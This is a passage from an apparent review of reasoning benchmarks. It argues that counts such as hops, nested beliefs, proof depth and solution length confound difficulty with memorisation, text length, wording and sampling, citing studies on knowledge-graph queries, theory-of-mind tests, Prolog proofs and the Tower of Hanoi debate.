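To see how much memory alone could achieve, Gregucci and colleagues made one small change to CQD, which uses a neural network to score each link in a query and then combines the scores. Their version, CQD-Hybrid, gives every link in the training graph a score of 1 and caps predicted links at 0.9.

CQD-Hybrid had the best score in 10 of 14 comparisons with four methods that do not look up training links, covering seven query shapes on two benchmarks. On FB15k-237, storing the graph raised CQD's score from 7.8 to 11.0 on three-link paths and from 48.5 to 52.7 on three-way intersections.

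It did not consistently improve scores on answers with every link missing. Scores stayed at 3.5 for two-link paths and fell from 7.3 to 3.8 for two-way intersections. They rose from 1.8 to 4.4 for three-link paths, but very few such three-link answers exist.

The experiment shows that a good single-link predictor with a stored graph can match more elaborate methods, but not that purely neural methods get their scores from memory. If CQD had memorised the training graph perfectly, storing the graph should have made little difference.

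Abbasi and Heindorf apply the same idea to individual links. For each link in a query, their method can either use CQD's prediction or look the link up in the known graph. A two-link path can therefore run in four ways. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct answer gets these ranks:

| First link | Second link | Rank of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up | Looked up | 500 |
| Predicted | Looked up | 480 |
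| Looked up | Predicted | 20 |
| Predicted | Predicted | 10 |

Predicting the first link improves the rank by 20 places if the second is looked up and by 10 if it is predicted, an average of 15. Predicting the second link improves it by 480 places if the first is looked up and by 470 if it is predicted, an average of 475. These averages, called Shapley values in game theory, add up to the total improvement of 490. Although the query has two links, almost all of the benefit comes from predicting the second.

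### Scores on rebalanced test sets

Gregucci and colleagues also built new test sets in which answers with several missing links are no longer rare. For each query shape, they sampled 10,000 answers with every link missing and 10,000 for each simpler query that an answer can reduce to. For three-link paths, for example, they sampled 10,000 answers with one missing link, 10,000 with two and 10,000 with three. The new version of FB15k-237 is called FB15k237+H.

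QTO's score on three-way intersections fell from 54.6 to 10.1. The table shows the best score that any of six methods achieved on FB15k237+H:

| Query shape | All answers | All links missing |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Two-link path | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Three-link path | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Four-link path | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Two-way intersection | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| Three-way intersection | 12.8 | 11.5 |
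| Four-way intersection | 23.8 | 19.8 |

On a path, going from one missing link to two makes a large difference, but a third and fourth add little. For intersections, scores rise with the number of missing links. All six methods did better on four-way than on two-way intersections, even with every link missing. Each extra condition adds a link for the model to predict but also rules out wrong candidates. The comparison is not controlled, since each shape has its own queries, but it does not support ranking the difficulty of intersections by their number of links.

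The low scores on long paths also raise the question of whether the models are using the query at all. Brunink, Daza and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Still Counts*, compared them with RELAX, a method that needs no training. Their example asks for the country of Aaron Judge's baseball team, when the graph lacks both the link from Judge to the Yankees and the link from the Yankees to the USA. RELAX proceeds as follows:

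1. It replaces Judge with "anyone" and counts the paths from any player through any team to each country. The USA and Canada get five paths each, Mexico three, and France and Spain one each.
2. It breaks ties by counting everything located in each country. The USA has 100 such links and Canada 80, so the USA comes first. France and Spain have 50 each.
3. It breaks the remaining tie by counting all links that lead to each country, which puts France ahead of Spain.

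This ranking would be the same for every baseball player. Even so, RELAX scored 3.9 on the three-link paths of FB15k237+H, about the same as the best neural method (4.0) and above QTO (3.7) and CQD (2.4). It was clearly worse on one-link queries (31.5 against 46.7) and on most queries with an intersection.

On long paths, the trained models do no better than RELAX, a method that ignores who the question is about. Brunink and colleagues found little overlap between the top answers of RELAX and those of the neural methods on complex queries, so the models are not simply imitating it. They also calculated the score from always picking the better of the QTO and RELAX rankings for each query. On two-link paths, this ideal combination scored 7.1, compared with 5.3 for QTO in their run and 4.0 for RELAX. The 7.1 is an upper bound, since picking the better ranking requires knowing the right answer.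 Any two methods that fail on different queries would also show some gain when combined this way.

Some paths contain steps that a solver can skip even when the graph is complete. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) audited PathQuestion, whose questions are labeled as two-hop or three-hop. In the PathQuestion-Large version, 95% of the three-hop reference paths visit some entity more than once. For 33.0% of its question records, the starting entity is an accepted answer, so a model can be right without taking any step.

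Hernandez and colleagues also put the questions back into the larger graphs that the benchmark's makers had taken them from. The questions, accepted answers and hop labels stayed the same, but the models' accuracy fell substantially because each entity now had more links to choose from.

### What language models remember

The training data of large language models covers many of the people and places in such questions. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three sets of questions meant to require facts from several documents. Without any documents, the models answered 31% to 82% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the question set.

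A model that answers correctly without documents may have remembered the answer itself, or remembered the separate facts and combined them. In the second case it still takes the reasoning steps, and memory replaces only finding the facts.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the people, places and other entities with unfamiliar ones, and used software to check that the structure of the reasoning stayed the same. Accuracy without documents fell to between 1% and 17%, partly because the researchers rejected any new question that a language model could answer without documents.

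With the right documents, GPT-5 correctly answered 84% of the original questions in HotpotQA, one of the three sets, but only 43% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 93% to 73%. The number of hops was the same, so the models may have been relying on memory even when they had the facts. But a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the altered questions and documents, and mistakes in them could account for part of the fall.

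### Four beliefs and one cake

Tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others know and believe, involve a different kind of step, the nested belief. For example, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is a fourth-order question because it contains four nested beliefs. Test makers usually treat higher-order questions as harder.

You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, propose counting events in the story instead. Their *effective order* takes three steps to compute:

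1. Split the question into layers: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on.
2. For each layer, find the latest event that settles it. What Amy thinks depends on the last event that changed her own belief. What Amy thinks Ben thinks depends on the last event that Amy saw and believes Ben saw too.
3. Count the different events.

If *s*ⱼ is the event that settles layer *j* of a question with *k* layers, the effective order is

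r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}|

Suppose first that all four friends stand together and watch the cake's last move, from the cupboard to the fridge. This one event settles all four layers, so the effective order is 1. The answer is "the fridge", which is also where the cake is, so a model that ignored every name in the question would still get it right.

Now consider a story in which people leave one by one and hear nothing about later moves:

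1. All four see the cake go into the cupboard.
2. Dan leaves. The others see it move to the fridge.
3. Carol leaves. Amy and Ben see it move to the oven.
4. Ben leaves. Amy moves it to the pantry.

| Layer | Event that settles it | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Amy thinks | 4 | Pantry |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks | 3 | Oven |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | 2 | Fridge |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks | 1 | Cupboard |

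Four different events settle the four layers, so the question has an effective order of 4. Its answer is "the cupboard".

A model can take a shortcut even on this question by considering only the last name, because Dan himself thinks the cake is in the cupboard. If Dan later looks through the window, unseen, and spots the cake in the pantry, the shortcut no longer works, because the correct answer is still the cupboard. The effective order is 4 in both versions.

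A solver may also need fewer than four steps when the effective order is 4, because the answer depends only on the event that settles the full chain. In this story, a solver can go straight to the last event that all four watched together and ignore the three events that settle the shorter chains. Those three events are therefore not mandatory in the way that some proof steps are.

It may be better to think of effective order as the number of places where a model could stop. If one event settles every layer, a model that stops at Amy's own belief still gives the right answer. In the second story, a model that stops early gives a wrong answer ("pantry", "oven" or "fridge").

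### How many questions have full order

A question has full effective order if a different event settles each of its layers. You and colleagues audited the highest-order questions in three existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Nested beliefs | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

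In Hi-ToM, only three of the 120 fourth-order questions have full order, and one or two events settle all four layers in 89 of the 120. The problem grows with nesting, since 40% of the second-order questions have full order.

The missing layers have three causes. In 54% of cases, another person in the chain saw the same event as the people before them, as in the first cake story. In 33%, people saw different parts of the story, but nothing happened to the object in between. In the remaining 13%, a claim or explicit statement in the story settles several layers at once.

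Answers can also be the same when the events differ. For 85% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, the correct answer matches either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's actual final location. A more basic problem is that the official answers to 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions differ between the two prompt formats Hi-ToM uses for each question.

### Scores on questions with full order

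You and colleagues built their own benchmark, HopToM, by planning who sees what before writing the stories. It has 100 underlying interactions, each written as both a story and a dialogue. Every version comes with five *certified* questions, one at each order from one to five, all with full effective order. Four current language models answered them directly, without extended thinking:

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
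|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Mean | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

Mean accuracy falls from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth, but it barely changes between second and third order and rises slightly from fourth to fifth. You et al. suggest that it rises because the deciding event comes earlier in the story as the order goes up, so a model that names an early location may be right at fifth order. The 200 questions at each order come from only ten basic plots, so quirks of a few plots could affect the averages.

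The results depend heavily on how the models answer. With extended thinking, mean accuracy was about 60% at fourth order and 58% at fifth. Providing seven answer options raised Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the certified questions from 35% to 89%, averaged over all orders, but left GPT-6 Sol's at about 55%. Options may help by letting a model eliminate wrong answers. The effective order is the same with or without options, so it cannot explain Claude's improvement.

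### Control questions and human readers

You and colleagues added control questions at orders two to five to test whether full order makes these questions hard. The controls have as many nested beliefs as the certified questions, but either one event settles several layers or the answer matches that of a simpler question. If full order causes the difficulty, the controls should be easier.

They also gave three of the stories to 20 people, who could not reread a story while answering:

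| Human accuracy | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Control | – | 76.7% | 55.0% | 41.7% | 11.7% |

The controls were much easier at second and fourth order, as expected. At third order people did slightly worse on them, and at fifth order there was no difference. There were only three stories, so the particular plots may matter more than the order. People also answered all the certified questions about a story before any of its controls, so practice or fading memory could have affected the results. The models could see the text while answering, so these figures are not a fair comparison between people and models.

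The models' results are also mixed. At fourth order, GPT-6 Sol did better on controls than on certified questions, though the gap was smaller than it was for people. The other three models in the table did poorly on both. Two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, did clearly better on controls at orders two to four, but this advantage shrank or reversed at fifth order.

Averaged over orders two to five, GPT-6 Sol got about 47% of the certified questions right and 55.5% of the controls. The other three models got 27–28% of the certified questions and between 32.5% and 38.8% of the controls. The control figures cover only the prose stories, while the certified figures also include the dialogues. All four models did better on the controls, as expected, but the gaps are far smaller than the fall in accuracy from first to fourth order.

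One reason may be that the controls are not very simple. Their mean effective order is 2.7 at fourth order and 3.1 at fifth, so several events still matter. You and colleagues point out that the gap is not very informative when both kinds of question are hard. But if effective order alone determined difficulty, fourth-order controls should be roughly as easy as certified questions of second or third order. For three of the four models they seem harder than that, which suggests that the nested wording or the stories cause some of the errors.

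### Where the models stop

Coinciding answers had a larger effect than expected from the controls. In a certified question, different events settle the layers, but the answer can still match that of a shorter chain, the first or last person's own belief, or the object's real location. On certified questions above first order, Gemma got 64% right and Qwen 56% when such a match existed, but both got only 10% when none did. All of these questions have full effective order, so effective order cannot explain the difference.

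Many of the wrong answers are consistent with the model stopping too early. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's would have been correct for a shorter chain, such as "Amy thinks Ben thinks".

You et al. also blocked the models' access to one paragraph at a time and measured how much less likely the original answer became. When the answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made it more than 100,000 times less likely, while hiding a paragraph that settled only a shorter chain had little effect. When a model had wrongly given the answer to a shorter chain, hiding the paragraph that settled that chain usually had the largest effect. The models therefore seem to rely mainly on one event, whatever the effective order, and they typically err by picking the wrong one.

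HopTrace, a method that You and colleagues propose, leaves that choice to a program. The language model only converts the story into a list of events, recording who saw each one and who knew they had seen it. The program then finds the deciding event. On the prose stories, the four models' mean accuracy with this method was 92% at first order, 67% at second, 73% at third, 70% at fourth and 81% at fifth. Deeper nesting no longer reduced accuracy after second order. On the 90 questions from the ten basic plots, the program made no mistakes when You and colleagues gave it a correct list, so the remaining errors on those questions came from how the models had read the story.

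## Length, wording and sampling vary along with the count

A story may well get harder to read as its count of beliefs or events rises, but the count doesn't measure that difficulty. Other things that affect accuracy can change with the count too. A graph of accuracy against the count combines all these effects, so it can exaggerate or hide the effect of the count itself.

### Deep problems that are easy in other ways

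NoRA's Test-D contains problems with a depth above 6, deeper than any in training. When Das and colleagues plotted the edge transformer's accuracy on it against depth, the curve was almost flat. The single-edge version did nearly as well at depth 12 as at depth 7. The multi-edge version dipped at depth 7 but then stayed about the same from 8 to 12. Some weaker networks even did better on Test-D than in the training range:

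| Model | Training range | Test-D |
|---|---|---|
| Edge transformer, single-edge | 88.5% | 74.1% |
| Edge transformer, multi-edge | 90.0% | 49.3% |
| EpiGNN (multiplication) | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| EpiGNN (minimum) | 45.1% | 66.5% |
| R-GCN | 34.7% | 67.2% |

R-GCN's accuracy nearly doubled on problems that were supposed to be harder.

Das and colleagues suspect that deep problems can be easier overall for these networks because of how they sampled the stories. They generated stories at random and kept those that met the limits of each test set. Random stories are rarely hard in several ways at once, and those with a high depth typically have few off-path edges, so these deep stories require less of the off-path reasoning that the networks are worst at.

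An invented example shows how this could flatten a curve. Suppose a network's accuracy falls by 20 points between depth 7 and depth 12 on both kinds of problem:

| | Depth 7 | Depth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without off-path edges | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy with off-path edges | 30% | 10% |
| Share of problems with off-path edges | 40% | 5% |
| Overall accuracy | 66% | 67% |

The overall figure rises slightly because the harder kind has almost disappeared from the sample. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

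Das and colleagues then compared problems of different depths with the same width and backtrack load. The multi-edge edge transformer's accuracy fell from above 0.8 at depth 4 to between about 0.2 and 0.6 at depth 6. Both depths are within the training limit, so depth reduced accuracy well before the range where the first graph looked flat. The multi-edge version was also clearly better than the other version in this comparison, although it had scored 25 points lower on Test-D.

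The comparison still doesn't isolate depth. Das and colleagues mention holding width and backtrack load fixed, but they don't mention fixing the off-path edge count, which they had linked to depth. Holding the backtrack load (the number of steps per entity) fixed also means that deeper problems involve more entities. At a load of 1, a four-step derivation involves four entities and a six-step derivation involves six, so the network has to combine information about more people and places.

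### Longer proofs come in longer texts

Sampling hid an effect of depth in NoRA. Text length can instead make depth look more important than it is, because longer proofs usually need more facts and rules, which lengthen the text. In Chen and Ma's CLUTRR experiment, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell on longer stories even when an exact table was used for all the composition.

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, measured the two effects separately. Their problems are small programs in Prolog, a logic programming language closely related to Datalog. One example, in ordinary words, has these rules:

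- An employee may access a system if they are approved for it and trained.
- An employee is approved for a system if the system is authorised and the employee is verified.
- An employee is verified if they have passed a background check.
- An employee has passed a background check if their identity is confirmed.

The facts are that Alice is trained, her identity is confirmed and the HR portal is an authorised system. The model has to decide whether the program proves that Alice may access the HR portal. It does, through a chain of four rules, so the query has depth 4.

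The benchmark has 2,400 queries, half of them provable, with depths from 0 to 22. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight language models, and most were close to the 50% expected from guessing once the depth exceeded 10. The best, GPT-5.5, got 67% right at depth 20. But every rule and fact in the programs is part of the proof, with no distractors, so the text grows with the proof, from a median of 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. The correlation between context length and depth was 0.97.

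A regression can estimate the effect of each variable with the other held constant, but it needs cases where the two come apart. With a correlation of 0.97 there are hardly any, and many ways of dividing the blame between them fit the data almost equally well. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation that high makes the variance of each estimated effect about 17 times larger than it would be if the variables were unrelated:

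1 / (1 − 0.97²) ≈ 17

The remedy was to ask several questions about the same program. The program about Alice can also supply a query of depth 3 (is she approved for the HR portal?), one of depth 2 (is she verified?) and one of depth 1 (has she passed a background check?). Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 programs with a maximum depth of 10 and asked about each at depths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with one provable and one unprovable query per depth. Every depth therefore came with the same texts. The table gives the mean accuracy of the four models that took both tests:

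| Depth | Original: median tokens | Original: accuracy | Shared context: median tokens | Shared context: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 2,604 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 2,604 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 2,604 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 2,604 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 2,604 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 2,604 | 68.3% |

Between depth 0 and depth 10, accuracy fell by 29 points in the original data and by 17 points with the text held constant. Depth matters, but considerably less than it appeared to in the original data.

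The regressions changed more dramatically. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of a correct answer when the variable rises by one standard deviation:

| Data | Context length | Proof depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original, all eight models | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Original, the four models in both tests | −1.48 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Shared context, the same four models | −0.54 | −0.36 |

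In the shared-context data, an increase of one standard deviation in length multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.58, and an increase of one standard deviation in depth multiplies them by about 0.70. A reader of the original data could have concluded that depth hardly mattered.

However, the rows are not on the same scale. A standard deviation of depth is about 6.9 levels in the original data, which runs to depth 22, but only 3.4 levels in the shared-context data, which stops at 10. If the researchers standardised each data set separately, as seems likely, the estimated effect of one level is about five times larger in the shared-context data, not two and a half times. Lengths presumably vary less there too, because all 50 programs have the same maximum depth.

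In the shared-context design, the number of irrelevant rules and the size of the proof still vary with depth. A shallow query now comes with many irrelevant rules, so its lower accuracy may reflect the difficulty of finding the relevant lines rather than length itself. A deeper query still has a much larger proof, even though the text is held constant, because depth in this benchmark is the length of the longest chain, not the total number of steps. In the original data, the median program has 9 rules at depth 4, 95 at depth 10 and about 2,400 at depth 22, and a proof needs all of them, so a query at depth 22 takes thousands of steps.

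### The same logic in different words

The wording of FLD×2 problems also changes with their depth label, and the label already overstates how many steps the deeper problems require. Juran and colleagues gave 763 of the problems to two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The models made more errors on problems with higher labels, and nearly all the errors were answers of "neutral", meaning that the facts neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis. But longer proofs also more often use a universal fact, which applies to everything of a certain kind. Among problems with the same label, gpt-oss's accuracy was 20 to 40 points lower when the proof used such a fact.

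Part of this link is built into the label, because the bookkeeping steps that FLD×2 counts make any proof with a universal fact longer.

The problem may lie in how FLD×2 phrases these facts, usually with "some", "somebody" or "something", as in "Something that is blue is kind". This is meant to say that all blue things are kind, but the models treated such sentences in their replies as statements about one unspecified thing. On that reading, "neutral" is often the correct answer.

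Juran and colleagues tested this on 161 problems whose planted proof uses such a fact. They changed only the quantifier, for example from "something" to "everything", and gave each version to each model three times. Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek. The uncertainty intervals for these gains are 0 to 13 points and −1 to 11 points, so either gain could be close to zero. They compared only replies from the same day, because replies to the unchanged prompts differed between two runs by as much as the effect they were looking for.

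Even a gain of 7 points is small next to the 20 to 40 points that gpt-oss loses on problems with universal facts. Most of that loss must have another cause, perhaps the work of matching a general statement to the right individual, or other features of the problems that contain such statements.

Wording has had a much larger effect in planning. Mystery Blocksworld is a version of PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles that replaces the words for blocks and actions with unrelated ones. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two versions are structurally identical, with the same plan lengths, unavoidable actions and number of shortest plans. Structural counts therefore can't explain the results they cite from Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in which language models' accuracy fell from as much as 62.6% on the original version to under 5% on the reworded one.

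Those models predate o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the gap may be much smaller for models that reason at length before answering. Pashby's kinship puzzles suggest this, since the penalty for nonsense words nearly disappeared once the models could reason before answering. The old result still shows that familiar wording can account for much of a model's score.

### When depth gives away the answer

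Depth can also be a clue to the answer. In a test that asks whether a statement is provable, test makers can count the depth of a provable statement from its proof. They must define depth some other way for unprovable statements, which have no proof, and a poor definition lets a network predict the answer from the structure of the problem.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, describe how this happens. An earlier practice was to measure unprovable statements by searching backwards from the query. Take a story with one fact, *a*, and four rules:

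- *a* → *b*
- *w* → *x*
- *x* → *y*
- *y* → *z*

The query is *z*. A backward search goes from *z* to *y*, *x* and *w* and then fails, so the problem has a backward depth of 3. A forward search starts from *a*, derives *b* and stops after one round. A provable statement of depth 3 would need at least three rounds.

Even when a data set has equal numbers of provable and unprovable statements at each backward depth, the forward search usually stops early on the unprovable ones if the problems are randomly generated. A network can then answer "provable" whenever the facts lead to long chains of conclusions, without checking whether any chain reaches the query. Vompa and Tammet instead balance the unprovable problems by how many rounds a forward search takes to run out of new conclusions.

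The generators they studied come from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* by Zhang and colleagues (2023), a classic demonstration of this kind of failure. One generator picks facts, rules and a query at random, then works out the answer. The other assigns truth values to the statements first and builds the rules around them. Both use the same simple logic, so a network that had learned to apply rules should solve problems from either. According to Juran and colleagues' summary, the language model BERT learned to solve problems from one generator but failed on those from another.

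Many features of a problem can reveal its answer, and most are unrelated to depth. In Vompa and Tammet's data from the first generator, whether the query was provable correlated with the number of rules (0.28) and with the number of times the query statement appeared (0.43). Both correlations are expected, because extra rules can only make more statements provable, and a statement that appears in many rules is more likely to be the conclusion of one whose conditions hold. Vompa and Tammet added edited copies of the problems with the opposite answers, which reduced the correlations to 0.02 and 0.08. They caution that a network might still exploit more complicated patterns.

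The same kind of clue affected a training experiment by Juran and colleagues. They compared training problems that required nearly all their planted steps with problems that required at most three, keeping the planted proofs equally long. Once both sets had negated hypotheses in equal proportions, no test showed a clear difference. The largest gain from the more demanding problems was 5 points, on the QMLTP test, with an interval that reached down to zero. Before the sets were balanced, the gain on that test was 11 points. Deep proofs more often end by contradicting a hypothesis that contains "not", so a model could partly tell contradictions from entailments by looking for that word.

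Models can associate depth with an answer even when the data is balanced. In the Prolog study, several models increasingly answered "unprovable" as the programs grew. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. It mentioned the missing fact in only 11% of its reasoning traces for those correct answers. Its accuracy on this balanced set was about 47%, but the same rejection rates would have given about 82% if nine out of ten deep queries had been unprovable.

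### Long solutions that need little search

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles graded by the length of their solutions. They reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. A dispute over the puzzles began in June 2025, mostly about Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing.

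In Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, a solver moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the other *n* − 1 back on top of it:

moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 31 moves with five disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. None of these moves requires a search, because every other move takes the smallest disk one peg further round in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk.

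In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents have to cross a river in a boat with *k* seats. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs and two seats, the solution takes 11 moves, but the solver has to look ahead to avoid dead ends.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has a shorter solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models had seen few examples. They say they use puzzle size mainly to track a model's performance within one puzzle, not to compare different puzzles.

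#### Were the answers simply too long?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on output. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. The models did very well when asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

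A hard limit on output cannot explain the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, while the models could produce 64,000. Lawsen accepts this in a corrected version and suggests that the models stop early even though they have room to continue. But Shojaee and colleagues found errors well before the end of the models' move lists, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Writing a program also tests something different from listing moves, because the recursive solution is a textbook exercise.

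Small errors can add up to a collapse by themselves. If each move is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is *p* raised to the number of moves. With *p* = 0.995:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Each move is equally reliable, but accuracy falls sharply because every extra disk doubles the length of the solution. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its version of the puzzle, models had to write the first *c* moves for ten disks with scrambled labels, which ruled out a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as *c* grew, and the decline fitted a model in which random errors accumulate.

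A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. If the rate were constant, an early first error would be equally likely with any number of disks, but Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when its sampling temperature was set to zero, which removes the randomness in its choice of words. Random word choice therefore can't be the main cause, though other small mistakes could be.

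Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed the need to produce a long answer. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model supplied only the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted replies and repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

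If a single call is wrong once in 1,000 times and the errors are independent, the chance that a wrong answer wins such a vote is about one in a billion. The model then has about a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves, compared with practically zero without voting. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks rose. So a long solution is no obstacle when the model never has to keep track of it. Shojaee and colleagues also supplied the strategy but asked for all the moves in one answer, and the strategy didn't improve their models' results.

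Newer models still fail on large puzzles when they have to write out the whole solution. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy dropped sharply, often by more than 50 points, beyond a size that varied by puzzle. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have since been superseded, so the limits may now be higher. Utsho and colleagues interpret an abrupt drop as a sign of brittle heuristics, because genuine reasoning should degrade gradually. But under their own formula for Tower of Hanoi, the same power of *p* as above, accuracy would drop abruptly even for a solver that applies the right method with rare slips.

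#### Five pairs are harder than a hundred

Lawsen also objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With three seats in the boat, at most five pairs can cross, but Shojaee and colleagues had included larger groups and scored every answer to them as a failure. They removed these cases from the revised paper and pointed out that their models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

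Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Tower of Hanoi, it began to fail at around eight disks, even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time. On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles and gave Gemini ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with two-seat puzzles, so the three-pair puzzle that Claude had failed was not hard for every model. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest puzzles had three seats and only four or five pairs.

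The number of seats explains the reversal. With four seats, one pair can take the others across one pair at a time. Every actor is always with their own agent, so every crossing is safe, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. With three seats, two pairs don't fit in the boat, so the solver has to split pairs up and search for a safe order.

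## How much of a model's error the counts explain

The River Crossing results conflict with the count, but some counts do predict errors, even when text length and wording are better controlled. In one such test, Juran and colleagues generated 600 problems in which every planted step is mandatory and the planted proof is the shortest. General statements in these problems always use "every", "all" or "no", which avoids the confusing "something" used in FLD×2.

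### When every step is mandatory

The models had to decide whether the facts prove the hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open ("neutral"). The table covers the 407 problems in which the facts settle the matter:

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (low effort) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b (low effort) | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
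| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| Number of problems | 29 | 73 | 139 | 166 |

For gpt-oss, the number of mandatory steps separates problems it nearly always solves from problems it nearly always fails, and more reasoning effort makes little difference. Gemma made only about ten errors, mostly on the deepest problems. DeepSeek made none, so the count explains nothing about its performance here. On problems with 13 or more mandatory steps, gpt-oss failed 90% of the time, Gemma 5% and DeepSeek 0%.

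Longer proofs also need more premises, but this doesn't explain the whole decline. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy fell from 58% on proofs of up to seven steps to 17% on proofs of 13 or more. In a regression on gpt-oss's high-effort answers, raising either the number of steps or the number of premises by one standard deviation roughly halved the odds of a correct answer.

The curve also doesn't fit a constant error rate per step. gpt-oss solved 89% of the shortest problems, which have about two steps each. If it completed every step with the same probability, that probability would be 94%, and it would solve about 73% of problems with five or six steps and 56% of those with ten. At low effort it solved 40% and 13%, so each step seems to become less reliable as the proof grows.

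The wrong answers were again "neutral". In every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the model reported that a premise was missing when it was in the text. Every model scored 97% to 99% on the neutral problems, but this is less impressive for gpt-oss, because a model that answers "neutral" when it fails to complete a long proof will get those problems right anyway.

### When several routes lead to the answer

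Most steps in the deeper FLD×2 problems are optional. gpt-oss did worse on problems with a low forced share (the fraction of the smallest proof that is mandatory), the opposite of what would be expected if more routes made a proof easier to find. With the label, the size of the smallest proof and the use of universal facts held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the forced share multiplied its odds of a correct answer by about 1.6. Juran and colleagues detected no such effect for DeepSeek.

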